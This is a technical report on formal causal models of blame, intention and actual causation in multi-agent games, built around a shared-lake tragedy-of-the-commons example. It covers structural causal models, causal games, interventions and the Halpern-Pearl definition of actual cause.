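# Formal Causal Models of Responsibility and Intention in Multi-Agent Games

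## Causal models, games and the questions they answer

Formal causal models of responsibility and intention define everyday ideas such as cause, blame, intent and harm mathematically. Computer scientists and philosophers write these definitions for situations in which the result for each agent depends on what the others do. The agents may be people, companies or computer programs. The definitions draw on two older subjects, causal modelling and game theory. Causal modelling describes how some quantities determine others and what follows when someone changes one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces it to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Game theory describes how agents choose when each has to consider the choices of the rest. Work that joins the two is still sparse, and Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) remarked in *Causes and Strategies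 in Multiagent Systems* that there had been little research on causality among strategic agents.

This report uses one example throughout, about a hundred fishermen who share a lake. It comes from *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* by Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), who wanted definitions that could also guide judgments about self-driving cars. The example is a version of the tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of how people ruin a resource they share. If ten or more of the fishermen overfish this year, the fish will die out and nobody will catch any in later years. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he concludes that holding back would not save the fish, and he overfishes too. All hundred reason this way, and the fish are gone by the end of the year.

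### Five questions about the lake

An investigator could start by asking who caused the fish to die. The answer depends on what happened and on the link between particular catches and the empty lake. Who could have prevented the deaths is a different question, and its answer depends on the options open to each fisherman, or to a group acting together, including options nobody took.

Blame is harder to pin down, and authors use the word differently. Naumov (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, ties it to prevention, giving the example of a man whom people blame for a tragedy because he failed to lock up a gun. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also consider what the agent believed at the time and what the agent would have had to give up to act otherwise. On their approach, two fishermen with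 identical catches can deserve different amounts of blame because they expected different things of their neighbours. Friedenberg and Halpern follow this approach but concede that the resulting definition matches at best one of the ways people use the word.

A definition of intention also has to settle whether a fisherman who fully expected the fish to die, but did not want them to, intended their deaths. The last question is who was harmed. Answering it requires a standard of comparison, and the choice is not obvious. A fisherman is worse off than he would have been if the fish had survived, but perhaps no worse off than if he alone had held back.

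### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of exogenous variables, whose values are set by factors outside the model, and endogenous variables, each of which has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables.

For the lake, let $A_i$ be 1 if fisherman $i$ overfishes and 0 if he limits his catch. Let $N$ be the number of men who overfish, and let $D$ be 1 if the fish die out and 0 if they survive. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest an exogenous variable $U_i$ behind each man's fishing, which stands for whatever makes him fish as he does. The equations are then

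$$A_i = U_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 100$$

$$N = A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_{100}$$

$$D = 1 \text{ if } N \geq 10, \text{ and } D = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The equals sign works here like an assignment in a computer program. The right-hand side determines the left, never the reverse. If somebody poisoned the lake, $D$ would become 1, but nobody would overfish as a result.

A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. In the story's context, every $U_i$ is 1. No variable in the model depends on itself, directly or indirectly, so one can solve the equations in order, first for each $A_i$, then for $N = 100$, then for $D = 1$. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider only such acyclic models, in which every context has exactly one solution, so the model and the context together determine every fact of the story. Someone who is unsure of the context can assign a probability to each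 possible context, and the model then determines the probability of everything else.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

An intervention sets a variable from outside. The model represents this by replacing the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving all the other equations unchanged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the flame in a gas grill normally depends on the gas and the igniter, but a cook could also pour in kerosene and light it with a match. The meat would then cook according to the new flame, while the gas knob stayed where it was. An intervention affects whatever depends on the changed variable, but not the variable's usual causes.

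Suppose a warden stops fisherman 1 from overfishing. The equation $A_1 = 0$ replaces $A_1 = U_1$, the other ninety-nine men carry on, and the solution is $N = 99$ and $D = 1$. This is written $[A_1 \leftarrow 0](D = 1)$, meaning that if $A_1$ were set to 0, $D$ would be 1. Stopping ninety men is still not enough, because ten remain, but stopping ninety-one reduces $N$ to 9 and the fish live. No man could have changed the outcome by acting differently on his own, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused it. This is one reason why definitions of actual cause need more than this simple test.

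Nothing in the model so far links one man's behaviour to another's, which hides a distinction that much of the subject depends on. We can add such a link through a market price. Suppose fish fetch a high price in half of all years, and all hundred men overfish in those years and none does in the others. Each man's equation becomes $A_i = P$, where $P$ is 1 when the price is high. We can now ask about fisherman 1 holding back in three ways, each with a different answer.

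| What one asks | Probability that the fish die |
|---|---|
| In some year, an onlooker sees fisherman 1 hold back. Will the fish die? | 0 |
| In a year picked at random, a warden forces fisherman 1 to hold back. Will the fish die? | 1/2 |
| Fisherman 1 overfished and the fish died. Would they have died if he had held back? | 1 |

An onlooker who sees fisherman 1 hold back of his own accord learns that the price was low and that everybody therefore held back. When the warden forces him to hold back, this reveals nothing about the price, and the other ninety-nine men will still overfish in half of all years. The last question is a counterfactual, which combines the two operations. We first infer from what actually happened that the price was high, then imagine fisherman 1 acting differently in that same year at that same price.

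Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives the general procedure in three steps. Abduction comes first: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the contexts. Action replaces the equation of the variable in question with the supposed value. Prediction solves the altered model. If $M_x$ is the model $M$ after that replacement, the value that $Y$ would have had if $X$ had been $x$, in context $u$, is

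$$Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u).$$

The procedure rules out what philosophers call backtracking, which here would mean inferring that if fisherman 1 had held back, the price must have been low, so the others would have held back too. This inference fails because the replacement removes the price's influence on fisherman 1.

Pearl's example is a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination that philosophers have long discussed. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Judging the first means keeping the fact that Kennedy died and adding the information that Oswald did not kill him. Judging the second means changing the model so that Oswald does not shoot, which leaves open whether Kennedy dies.

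Backward-looking counterfactuals of this sort are hard to test. Pearl's medical example is the share of patients who recovered under a treatment and would not have recovered without it. No experiment can measure that share directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. An investigator at the lake has the same problem, because the year in question happened only once. Answers about responsibility therefore depend heavily on the equations, and if two people write different equations, there may be no experiment that could settle their dispute.

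### Games

The equation $A_i = U_i$ records that a man overfishes and gives no reason for it. In the story the reason is what he expects of the others, and game theory is the standard way to describe reasons of that kind. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a utility for each player, which is a number for how well things turn out for him under every combination of actions. Friedenberg and Halpern put no numbers on the catches, so take some simple ones. A limited catch is worth 1, an overfished catch is worth 2, and a lake that still has fish in later years is worth 10 to every man. The utility of fisherman $i$ is then

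$$V_i = 1 + A_i + 10(1 - D).$$

If everyone overfishes, each man gets 2. If everyone holds back, each gets 11.

A policy is a rule that gives a player's choice for each observation he might make before choosing. The fishermen choose without seeing one another, so each one's policy is a single choice, or a probability of making it. If one fisherman chose last, after counting how many others had overfished, his policy could depend on the count. For example, he could overfish unless the count was exactly nine. A policy profile consists of one policy for each player.

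A player's best response is the policy that gives him the highest expected utility, given what the others do or what he believes they will do. For a fisherman who sees nothing beforehand, overfishing adds 1 to his catch whatever happens. It costs him something only if exactly nine others overfish, because only then does his own catch tip the lake over. Call his probability for that event $p$. The expected gain from overfishing is

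$$1 - 10p,$$

so overfishing is the best response whenever $p$ is below one tenth. If he is 95% sure that at least ten others will overfish, $p$ cannot exceed 0.05, and the gain is at least 0.5. The belief in the story does its work this way, though "very likely" is not quite sufficient by itself. Had the future of the lake been worth 1,000 to him, a 5% chance of being the decisive man would have been reason enough to hold back. The argument needs the chance of being decisive to be small compared with what is at stake, and it will be if he expects nearly everyone to overfish.

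A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which every player's policy is a best response to the others, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players may randomise. His proof pairs each profile with the set of profiles that are best responses to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some profile belongs to its own set, which makes it an equilibrium.

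On the lake, all hundred men overfishing is an equilibrium, because any one of them who held back would lose 1 without saving the fish. If everyone held back, one man could take the bigger catch and the fish would still survive, so that is not an equilibrium. The fish do survive in the equilibria where exactly nine men overfish. None of the nine gains by stopping, and any of the other ninety-one who joined them would gain 1 and lose 10. There are about 1.9 trillion ways to choose the nine, and in every one of them each fisherman gets 11 or 12, instead of the 2 he gets when everyone overfishes.

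Nash pointed out that a player's expected payoff can differ from one equilibrium of a game to another, except in two-person games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The lake is an extreme case. The fishermen reach the bad outcome because each correctly expects the others to act in ways that lead to it, not because the definition of equilibrium selects it.

### Agents who respond to change

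When the warden stopped fisherman 1, the calculation assumed that the other men's equations stayed the same. Causal modelling makes this assumption throughout. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) traces its history in the field and credits Pearl with a detailed account of why a causal mechanism should stay the same when outside influences disturb other mechanisms. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) divides the assumption into two principles: intervening on one mechanism does not affect the others, and data about one mechanism carry no information about the others. Both are sensible for a gas grill, where kerosene does not change how the knob controls the gas.

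With fishermen, however, the effect of an intervention can depend on whether they know about it before they choose. If the warden stops ninety of the hundred from overfishing and the equations are held fixed, the remaining ten overfish and the fish die. If the ten hear of the plan before they choose, each knows that at most nine others can overfish. If all nine do, his own choice decides whether the fish live. Overfishing would then bring him 2 and holding back would bring him 11, so all ten overfishing is no longer an equilibrium. Leaving randomised policies aside, exactly nine of them overfish in every equilibrium of the new game, and the fish live.

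The principle about information also fails. In the original game, again assuming nobody randomises, either nine men overfish in equilibrium or all hundred do. Someone who learns that ten particular men have a policy of overfishing can therefore infer that the other ninety do too.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) state in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that game-theoretic models break the assumption of independent mechanisms. An intervention's effect depends on when it occurs relative to the agents' choice of policies because, as Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) explain in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, agents can adapt to a change only if they learn of it before they choose.

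An attempt to repair the ordinary model might give each fisherman's policy its own equation, with the other fishermen's policies as inputs, but the equations would then be circular. Fisherman 1's best response depends on fisherman 2's policy, which depends in turn on fisherman 1's, so the equations are no longer guaranteed to have exactly one solution. If everybody had known in advance that fisherman 1 would hold back, the other ninety-nine might all have overfished and the fish would have died, or exactly nine might have overfished and the fish would have lived. Hammond and colleagues accept both answers. Their causal games, which are causal models with decisions and utilities among the variables, return a set of results, one for each way the agents could rationally have played.

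## Causal games: decisions, knowledge and strategies in one model

Causal games extend the multi-agent influence diagram, which Koller and Milch developed in the early 2000s to represent and solve games efficiently. In a paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, Hammond and colleagues gave the diagram's arrows a causal meaning and added nodes for the agents' policies. One model can then represent what each agent knows and wants, and how each would react to a change.

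### Influence diagrams with several agents

A multi-agent influence diagram has chance nodes for things that no agent controls, decision nodes for the agents' choices, and utility nodes for how well things turn out for each agent. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that its value depends on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the node where the arrow starts when choosing.

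For the lake, the diagram has a decision node for each fisherman, a chance node for the number of men who overfish, another for whether the fish die, and a utility node for each man. No arrows run between the decisions, because each man chooses without seeing what the others choose. If the last man could see the other ninety-nine decisions before making his own, an arrow would run from each of them to his.

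A missing arrow can matter as much as a present one. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with the economist Michael Spence's model of a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. An arrow runs from the worker's temperament to the worker's decision but not to the firm's, because the hiring system's only input is whether the worker has a degree.

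The modeller gives each chance and utility node a probability distribution that depends on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Decision nodes have no distribution until the agents choose their policies. If $\pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$ is the probability that an agent chooses $d$ at decision $D$ after observing $\mathrm{pa}_D$, then a policy profile $\pi$ gives every combination of values $v$ the probability

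$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(v) = \prod_{V \text{ not a decision}} \Pr(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V) \times \prod_{D \text{ a decision}} \pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D).$$

Expected utilities follow from these probabilities, and equilibria follow from the expected utilities.

In Koller and Milch's diagrams, an arrow between two chance nodes may reflect only a correlation. A causal game must also give the right probabilities after someone sets any of its variables from outside, whatever policies the agents choose. To support counterfactuals, a structural causal game gives each variable its own exogenous variable and each chance and utility node an equation. Once the agents have chosen their policies, the result is an ordinary structural causal model.

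Hammond and colleagues assume that the exogenous variables are independent of one another, so a fish price that affects all hundred men would need its own node in the diagram.

### Two robots in a warehouse

The paper's main example is the job market. The paper uses a second example, with two robots, to compare kinds of equilibrium. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it breaks something with probability 1/3. Robot two maintains the warehouse and decides whether to patrol. It sees robot one's speed but not whether anything is broken, so its decision has an information link from robot one's decision but not from the breakage. A patrol repairs whatever is broken, but half the time it also obstructs robot one and the order fails.

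Robot one receives 5 for a quick order and 2 for a slow one, and loses 3 if it breaks something. If robot two obstructs it, it ends up with 0. Robot two receives 6 if everything ends up in good repair and pays 1 for patrolling. When robot one moves quickly and nobody patrols, it can therefore expect $5 - 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 4$, and a patrol halves this to 2. The expected payoffs, with robot one's first, are:

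| | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Robot two does better to patrol if robot one is quick and to stay put if it is slow. But the profile in which robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols regardless of what it sees is still a Nash equilibrium. Robot one would get only 1 by slowing down, and robot two loses nothing by having a bad rule for a situation that never arises. Game theorists call such a rule a non-credible threat, because robot two would do better not to follow it if robot one did slow down.

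A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring best responses in every part of the game that can be solved separately. Robot two must then patrol only when robot one is quick. Robot one now gets 2 at either speed, so it could reasonably choose either. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium can rule out more equilibria because it also requires the policies to remain best when the other agents make occasional mistakes. Suppose robot two makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$ after seeing a quick robot and $\varepsilon'$ after seeing a slow one. Moving quickly is then worth $2 + 2\varepsilon$ and moving slowly $2 - \varepsilon'$, so robot one moves quickly. Hammond and colleagues also use these payoffs to score robot one's blame for breakages and to work out what robot two intends.

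### Policies and parameters as nodes

A mechanised game extends the ordinary diagram to show how the agents arrive at their policies. Every decision node gets a new parent that represents the agent's policy, and every other node gets one that represents its parameters, such as the 1/3 chance of a breakage. Arrows between these new nodes show which policies and parameters an agent has to consider when choosing its own policy.

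A rationality relation then specifies how each agent chooses. For every setting of the other policies and parameters, it gives the set of policies that the agent might adopt. If agents play best responses, the relation for a decision $D$ of agent $i$ is

$$r_D(\pi_{-D}, \theta) = \arg\max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}_{(\pi_D,\, \pi_{-D})}\big[U^i\big],$$

where $\pi_{-D}$ stands for the policies at all other decisions, $\theta$ for the parameters and $U^i$ for agent $i$'s total utility. The relation returns a set because an agent may be indifferent between several policies. A policy profile that satisfies every agent's relation is a rational outcome, and when each agent makes only one decision, the rational outcomes under this relation are the Nash equilibria. The modeller can substitute another relation, for example one for agents who settle for anything close enough to the best.

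The choice of relation affects the arrows too. If robot two plays an ordinary best response, its policy depends on robot one's, because robot one's policy determines which situations arise. Robot one's policy also depends on robot two's, so the arrows form a cycle. Under subgame perfection, robot two has to respond well to both speeds whatever robot one plans to do, so the arrow from robot one's policy to robot two's disappears, and we can solve the game by starting with robot two.

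One can often work out these arrows from the diagram without any numbers. Hammond and colleagues prove that a graphical test for best responses finds an arrow exactly when some choice of numbers would make that policy or parameter matter to the agent.

### Changes that agents know about, and changes they do not

With policies in the model, the two ways of stopping a fisherman are two different kinds of intervention. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary node after the agents have chosen their policies, as when the warden turns up unannounced. To calculate its effect, one solves the game and then alters the result. A pre-policy intervention changes one of the new nodes before the agents choose their policies, so one alters the game before solving it.

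A post-policy intervention holds policies fixed, but actions can still change. Suppose an engineer makes robot one move slowly without telling robot two in advance. Robot two still sees a slow robot and applies its existing policy. If that policy is to patrol only behind a quick robot, robot two stays put and robot one gets 2. If the policy is to patrol regardless, robot one gets 1. If the engineer had announced the change beforehand, robot two would have chosen a policy of not patrolling behind a slow robot, and robot one would have got 2 for certain.

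The difference is larger in the job market. Suppose a job raises the worker's payoff by 5, and university lowers it by 1 for a hard-working person and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Half of all workers are hard-working. In some equilibria nobody goes to university, and the firm hires people without degrees. Since it never meets a graduate, its policy may be to reject them without any effect on its payoff. Under that policy, a worker forced to attend without the firm's knowledge would get no job and have an expected payoff of −1.5. In other equilibria the firm hires graduates, and the same worker would expect 3.5. If the firm knows beforehand that everyone will attend, it can't infer temperament from a degree, and it does best to hire every graduate. The worker's expected payoff is then 3.5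 whatever equilibrium would otherwise have held.

We can now write down the set of answers that a causal game returns. If $\mathcal{M}_\mathcal{I}$ is the game after an intervention $\mathcal{I}$ and $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}_\mathcal{I})$ is its set of rational outcomes, then the answer to "how probable is $x$ after $\mathcal{I}$?" is

$$\big\{\Pr{}^{\pi}(x_\mathcal{I}) : \pi \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}_\mathcal{I})\big\}.$$

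After a purely post-policy intervention the rational outcomes are those of the original game.

The question has to specify whether it concerns every equilibrium or only some to get a yes-or-no answer. Suppose we ask whether the fish die if the warden secretly stops fisherman 1. Leaving randomised policies aside, they die in the equilibrium where all hundred men overfish and survive in the equilibria where nine do. So the answer is yes if we ask whether they die in some equilibrium, and no if we ask whether they die in every one. Evidence can rule out some equilibria. If we know that the fish in fact died, only the first equilibrium fits, and the answer is yes. An analyst can also report the highest and lowest answers, or put a probability on each equilibrium and average. According to Hammond and colleagues, the closest earlier framework, settable systems, builds the procedure for selecting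 one equilibrium into the model, so it doesn't produce this range of answers.

### Counterfactuals when agents randomise or could have coordinated differently

Counterfactuals in games follow Pearl's three steps, but two complications arise that a model without agents does not have.

What a randomising agent would have done in another situation can depend on how it randomises. Suppose robot two patrols half the time, whether it sees a quick robot or a slow one. It might toss one coin in advance and obey it in either case, or use a separate coin for each. Nobody could tell which method it uses from how often it patrols. But if it saw a quick robot and patrolled, it would also have patrolled on seeing a slow one if it used one coin, and would have done so with probability one half if it used two. Hammond and colleagues assume separate, independent coins for each observation and each policy.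 This is a convention, and it could decide a dispute about what a randomising agent would have done.

The other complication is which equilibrium to use in the imagined world. A post-policy change raises no difficulty, because the policies stay the same. For a pre-policy change, there are two options. The simplicity principle works out every policy afresh, regardless of what the agents actually chose. The closest possible world principle keeps the actual policies except where the change gives cause to revise them. The paper mostly uses the simplicity principle, but acknowledges that it can discard relevant information. For example, if everyone had known in advance that fisherman 1 would hold back, the simplicity principle would allow both outcomes for the fish, even though we know that the other men had all chosen to overfish.

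### Home insurance

The paper's largest application concerns British home insurance. Firms charged new customers a low price and raised it at renewal, so customers who never switched paid more. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed to ban firms from charging new and existing customers different prices. It expected that fewer customers would switch, that prices would rise for those who switched and fall for those who renewed, and that customers would be better off on average.

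Hammond and colleagues model two firms and one customer, with figures based on the market between 2013 and 2018. A policy costs a firm £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer. Of all customers, 72% are savvy and can switch firms at a cost of £38, and the rest never switch. Hammond and colleagues assume that 60% of customers start with firm one. Each firm knows which firm the customer is currently with but not whether the customer is savvy. The ban is a pre-policy intervention because the firms learn of it before they set their prices. It removes the information links in the diagram from the customer's current firm to the two prices.

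Before the ban, each firm charges new customers £206 and renewing customers £244, which is £206 plus the cost of switching. Savvy customers are therefore indifferent between staying and leaving. The authors count four equilibria, in which savvy customers leave neither firm, only firm one, only firm two, or both. The shares of all customers who switch are 0%, 43.2%, 28.8% and 72% respectively. After the ban, firm one charges everybody £288 and firm two charges everybody £250. Only firm one's savvy customers might now leave, so the share who switch is either 0% or 43.2%.

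| | Before the ban | Ban | Ban and free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for a new customer | £206 | £250 | £224 |
| Price on renewal | £244 | £250 or £288 | £224 |
| Average share who switch | 36% | 21.6% | not given |
| Customer's average gain | £52 | about £23 | £72 |

On these figures, the regulator was right about switching and the price switchers pay, but wrong about renewals and customers overall, because both firms make more profit by charging their captive customers a high price than by competing for new ones. Also removing the cost of switching lowers the price to £224 for everyone and leaves customers £20 better off than before the ban.

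The averages of 36% and 21.6% depend on a uniform prior, which makes every equilibrium equally likely. Nothing in the model supports this assumption, and without it the model does not determine even whether the ban raised or lowered switching. If no savvy customer switched before the ban and all of firm one's savvy customers switched after it, the ban would have raised switching from 0% to 43.2%.

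A more basic problem is that the prices do not form an equilibrium of the model as described. At £288 and £250, firm one's savvy customers are indifferent between staying and leaving, and either way one of the firms would gain by cutting its price by £1. If they leave, firm one earns an average of £13.78 per customer in the market, but it could keep them all and earn £48.60 by charging £287. If they stay, firm two earns £17.60, but it could win them over and earn £35.78 by charging £249. The pre-ban equilibria with switching fail for the same reason, since a firm whose savvy customers leave at £244 would do better to charge £243. The case is a useful example of how to analyse a regulatory question with a causal game, but its figures are poor evidence about the ban itself.

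### Game trees and concurrent game structures

Game theorists more often draw a game that unfolds in time as a tree. Each branch is a possible move or chance event, each path from the root to a leaf is a complete history, and points that an agent cannot tell apart are marked as a group. Hammond and colleagues show how to translate between these trees and causal games in both directions, and prove that the translation preserves Nash equilibria.

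A causal game's diagram can be much smaller than the game tree. The lake example needs 202 nodes as a causal game, but a tree that splits on one fisherman after another ends in $2^{100}$ leaves. The diagram can also show that parts of a game are separate when the tree does not. In one timed test, most of the players were in pairs, and each pair played its own game of matching pennies. The diagram lets a computer solve each pair's game separately. With nine players, solving the tree took about a thousand times as long as solving the game from the diagram.

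Trees can represent interventions too, whether made before or after the agents choose their strategies, but only if the changed move depends on earlier moves in the tree. Counterfactual answers can also depend on the order in which the modeller drew the branches, unless all the chance events come first. However, a tree is more natural when one early move ends the game and another leads to many more rounds.

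Kerkhove and colleagues use a different model, the concurrent game structure. It consists of states of the world, the moves open to each agent in each state, and a rule for which state follows when all the agents move together. Such structures are useful for analysing what a group of agents could bring about. Kerkhove and colleagues also show how to build one from a structural causal model.

The example is a car controlled jointly by a human driver and a driving assistant, which receives signals from an obstacle detector. There is an obstacle ahead and the driver is distracted. In the causal model, the detector signals, the assistant brakes and the car does not crash. To build the game structure, the modeller first decides which variables belong to agents, here the driver, the detector and the assistant. Agents move in causal order, so the driver and the detector move first, followed by the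 assistant, whose variable depends on theirs. Each move is an intervention that sets the agent's variable, and the equations then determine the variables that belong to no agent. The result is a tree with one starting state, four states after the first moves and eight after the assistant's move.

On one path through this tree, every agent does what its equation prescribes. The paper's main result uses this path to connect causes with strategies. A group's choice of actions is an actual cause of an outcome, in a sense that Halpern and Pearl defined, exactly when the group has a strategy to prevent that outcome while all the others act as the causal model prescribes. For instance, if the detector had stayed silent, the assistant would have followed its equation and driven on, and the car would have crashed. Staying silent was therefore a strategy to prevent the safe outcome, so the detector's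 signal is a cause of that outcome.

The condition that the others follow their equations is a strong one. They have no utilities, so they don't consider whether another action would serve them better. The result therefore links causes to what a group can do, whereas a causal game models what rational agents will do. The game structure also grows quickly, because its size is proportional to a table of the equations that lists every combination of values. For the lake, that table would be enormous.

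### Changes that only some agents see

Hammond and colleagues treat each change as visible either to every agent or to none. Mishra and colleagues remove this restriction. In the job market, for example, the worker may have a second offer that the firm does not know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that it has not told the worker about.

They reduce all interventions to four basic ones: setting an ordinary variable, setting a policy or parameter, adding a variable and removing one. They prove that any change to a causal game is some combination of these. They also prove that, whichever changes each agent can see, there is a sequence of basic steps in which every agent's view of the game matches some stage. The sequence may undo earlier steps. At each stage, the calculation solves the game, fixes the policies of the agents who will see no further changes, and makes the next change.

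One example is a prisoner's dilemma. If Alice and Bob both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves two. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five. In the only equilibrium, both confess and serve a total of four years. The authorities then decide that both will go free if both stay silent, but tell only Alice. She sees a second equilibrium in which both stay silent, while Bob still sees only the old one. If Alice chooses between the two at random and Bob confesses, the offer of leniency raises the expected total to 4.5 years. The authorities could get the same result by deceiving Alice, announcing the offer to her and then withdrawing it before Bob chooses.

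However, much depends on Alice's coin toss. Even under the new terms, staying silent never gets her a shorter sentence than confessing, and it adds three years if Bob confesses. If she thought there was any chance that Bob would confess, she would confess too, and the total would stay at four.

The same method covers commitment, where one agent fixes its policy in advance and lets the others know. This is a pre-policy intervention on the agent's own policy. In an example that Mishra and colleagues take from earlier work, a leader gets a payoff of 2 in the only equilibrium. By committing to an action that would otherwise be worse for it, the leader changes the follower's best response and gets 3.

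Interventions can also change incentives as a side effect. If a regulator hides degrees from the firm in the job market, the firm loses that information and no longer has any reason to consider how workers decide whether to go to university.

### What the modeller has to assume

Causal games treat the structure of the game and its parameters as common knowledge, so every agent knows them and knows that the others do. The firm does not know whether a particular worker is lazy, but it knows how many workers are. In the lake example, every fisherman must know that the limit is ten and what the fish are worth to everyone else. In a Nash equilibrium, he must also be right about the others' policies. This excludes a fisherman who overfishes because he wrongly expects everyone else to, although such mistakes matter a great deal when people assign blame. Models in which agents disagree about the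 game drop the common-knowledge assumption, but are more complicated.

The modeller also chooses the variables, which can determine what the model is able to express. Kerkhove and colleagues take as given which variables belong to agents. If the modeller of the car treats the obstacle detector as part of the environment, the detector has no strategy and cannot be responsible for anything. The modeller chooses the rationality relation too, and in the two-robot case this choice determines whether robot two can threaten to patrol behind a slow robot.

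A causal game may have too many equilibria to give a useful answer, as the trillions in the lake example suggest. It may also have none. Nash's theorem assumes that an agent can randomise once over complete plans. In a causal game, an agent usually randomises separately at each decision, so an agent that makes two choices without remembering the first cannot coordinate them. Hammond and colleagues describe a game with such an agent that has no equilibrium when agents randomise separately at each decision. An equilibrium does exist if agents remember everything they have seen and done, though a somewhat weaker condition is enough.

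Even when equilibria exist, finding them can take too long. Mishra and colleagues concede that their procedure is intractable in general, and they expect such methods to be practical only when there are few agents and actions and the diagram is simple.

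## When one agent's action causes an outcome, and to what degree

No fisherman acting alone could have saved the fish by holding back. Under the but-for test, the usual legal test of causation, an action caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. By that test, none of the hundred men caused the loss of the fish.

The test can fail badly, as a well-known smaller example shows. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw does not pass the but-for test. Yet nearly everyone would say that her throw, not Billy's, broke the bottle.

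In this pattern, which philosophers call preemption, one process produces the outcome and cuts off another that would have produced it. The lake is a case of overdetermination, because far more men overfished than it took to kill the fish, and nobody's catch cut off anybody else's. A definition of actual cause, meaning a particular event that in fact brought about a particular outcome, has to handle both patterns.

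### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition based on structural causal models in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. For the bottle, let $ST$ and $BT$ be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ and $BH$ be 1 if their rocks hit the bottle while it is intact, and $BS$ be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are

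$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \times (1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH).$$

Let $X$ be one or more variables with the actual values $x$, and let $\varphi$ be the outcome. Under the modified definition, $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
- **AC2.** There are other values $x'$ for $X$, and a set $W$ of other variables with actual values $w$, such that the outcome disappears when we change $X$ and hold $W$ fixed: $[X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
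- **AC3.** $X$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

If $W$ is empty, AC2 is simply the but-for test. AC3 keeps out irrelevant extras, such as Suzy's throwing and sneezing.

| | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| AC1 | Met: she threw and the bottle shattered. | Met: he threw and the bottle shattered. |
| AC2 | Met: hold $BH$ at its actual value of 0 and set $ST$ to 0. Neither rock hits, and the bottle survives. | Not met: set $BT$ to 0, and Suzy's rock still hits, whatever else we hold at its actual value. |
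| AC3 | Met: a single event has no smaller part that could do the work. | Irrelevant, because AC2 has failed. |

Suzy's throw counts as a cause because of a strange possible world in which she doesn't throw, Billy does, and his perfectly accurate rock somehow misses an intact bottle. Halpern defends this by arguing that we call Suzy's throw the cause because her rock actually hit the bottle and Billy's didn't. The verdict also depends on including $SH$ and $BH$ in the model. With only $ST$, $BT$ and $BS$, the two throws are interchangeable, and no definition could distinguish them.

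### When an outcome has more causes than it needed

Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. The 2001 version of AC2 allows us to set other variables to values they did not actually have, so we can suppose that nobody dropped a match. The forest then burns only if lightning strikes. The lightning also meets a further condition, that it be sufficient for the fire under that supposition, so it is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the match. The modified definition allows us to hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Neither event is then a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is part of a cause.

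In the lake example, the fish survive only if at least ninety-one fishermen hold back. The 2001 definition counts each man's overfishing as a cause because it lets us suppose that ninety others held back. Under the modified definition, a cause is the combined overfishing of a group of ninety-one men. Each man belongs to many such groups, so his overfishing is part of a cause.

Halpern favors the stricter rule because free supposition produces too many causes. Say candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. Under both older versions, the two people who voted for B helped to cause A's victory. If eight of A's voters had chosen C instead, A would have 9 votes, B 2 and C 8, and a B voter who switched to C would produce a tie. Under the modified definition, B's voters are not part of any cause of A's victory.

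A case of two polluters is less favourable to the modified definition. One company dumps 100 kilograms into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the older versions, the answer for the smaller polluter depends on whether the larger one could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. The law tends to treat the smaller company as a contributor, and Halpern concedes that the right answer is unclear.

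### A rival definition

The philosopher Ned Hall proposed a different restriction, called the H-account. To show that $X$ caused $Y$, we choose a causal path from $X$ to $Y$ and may suppose changes to variables off that path. But these changes must not alter any variable on the path while $X$ keeps its actual value.

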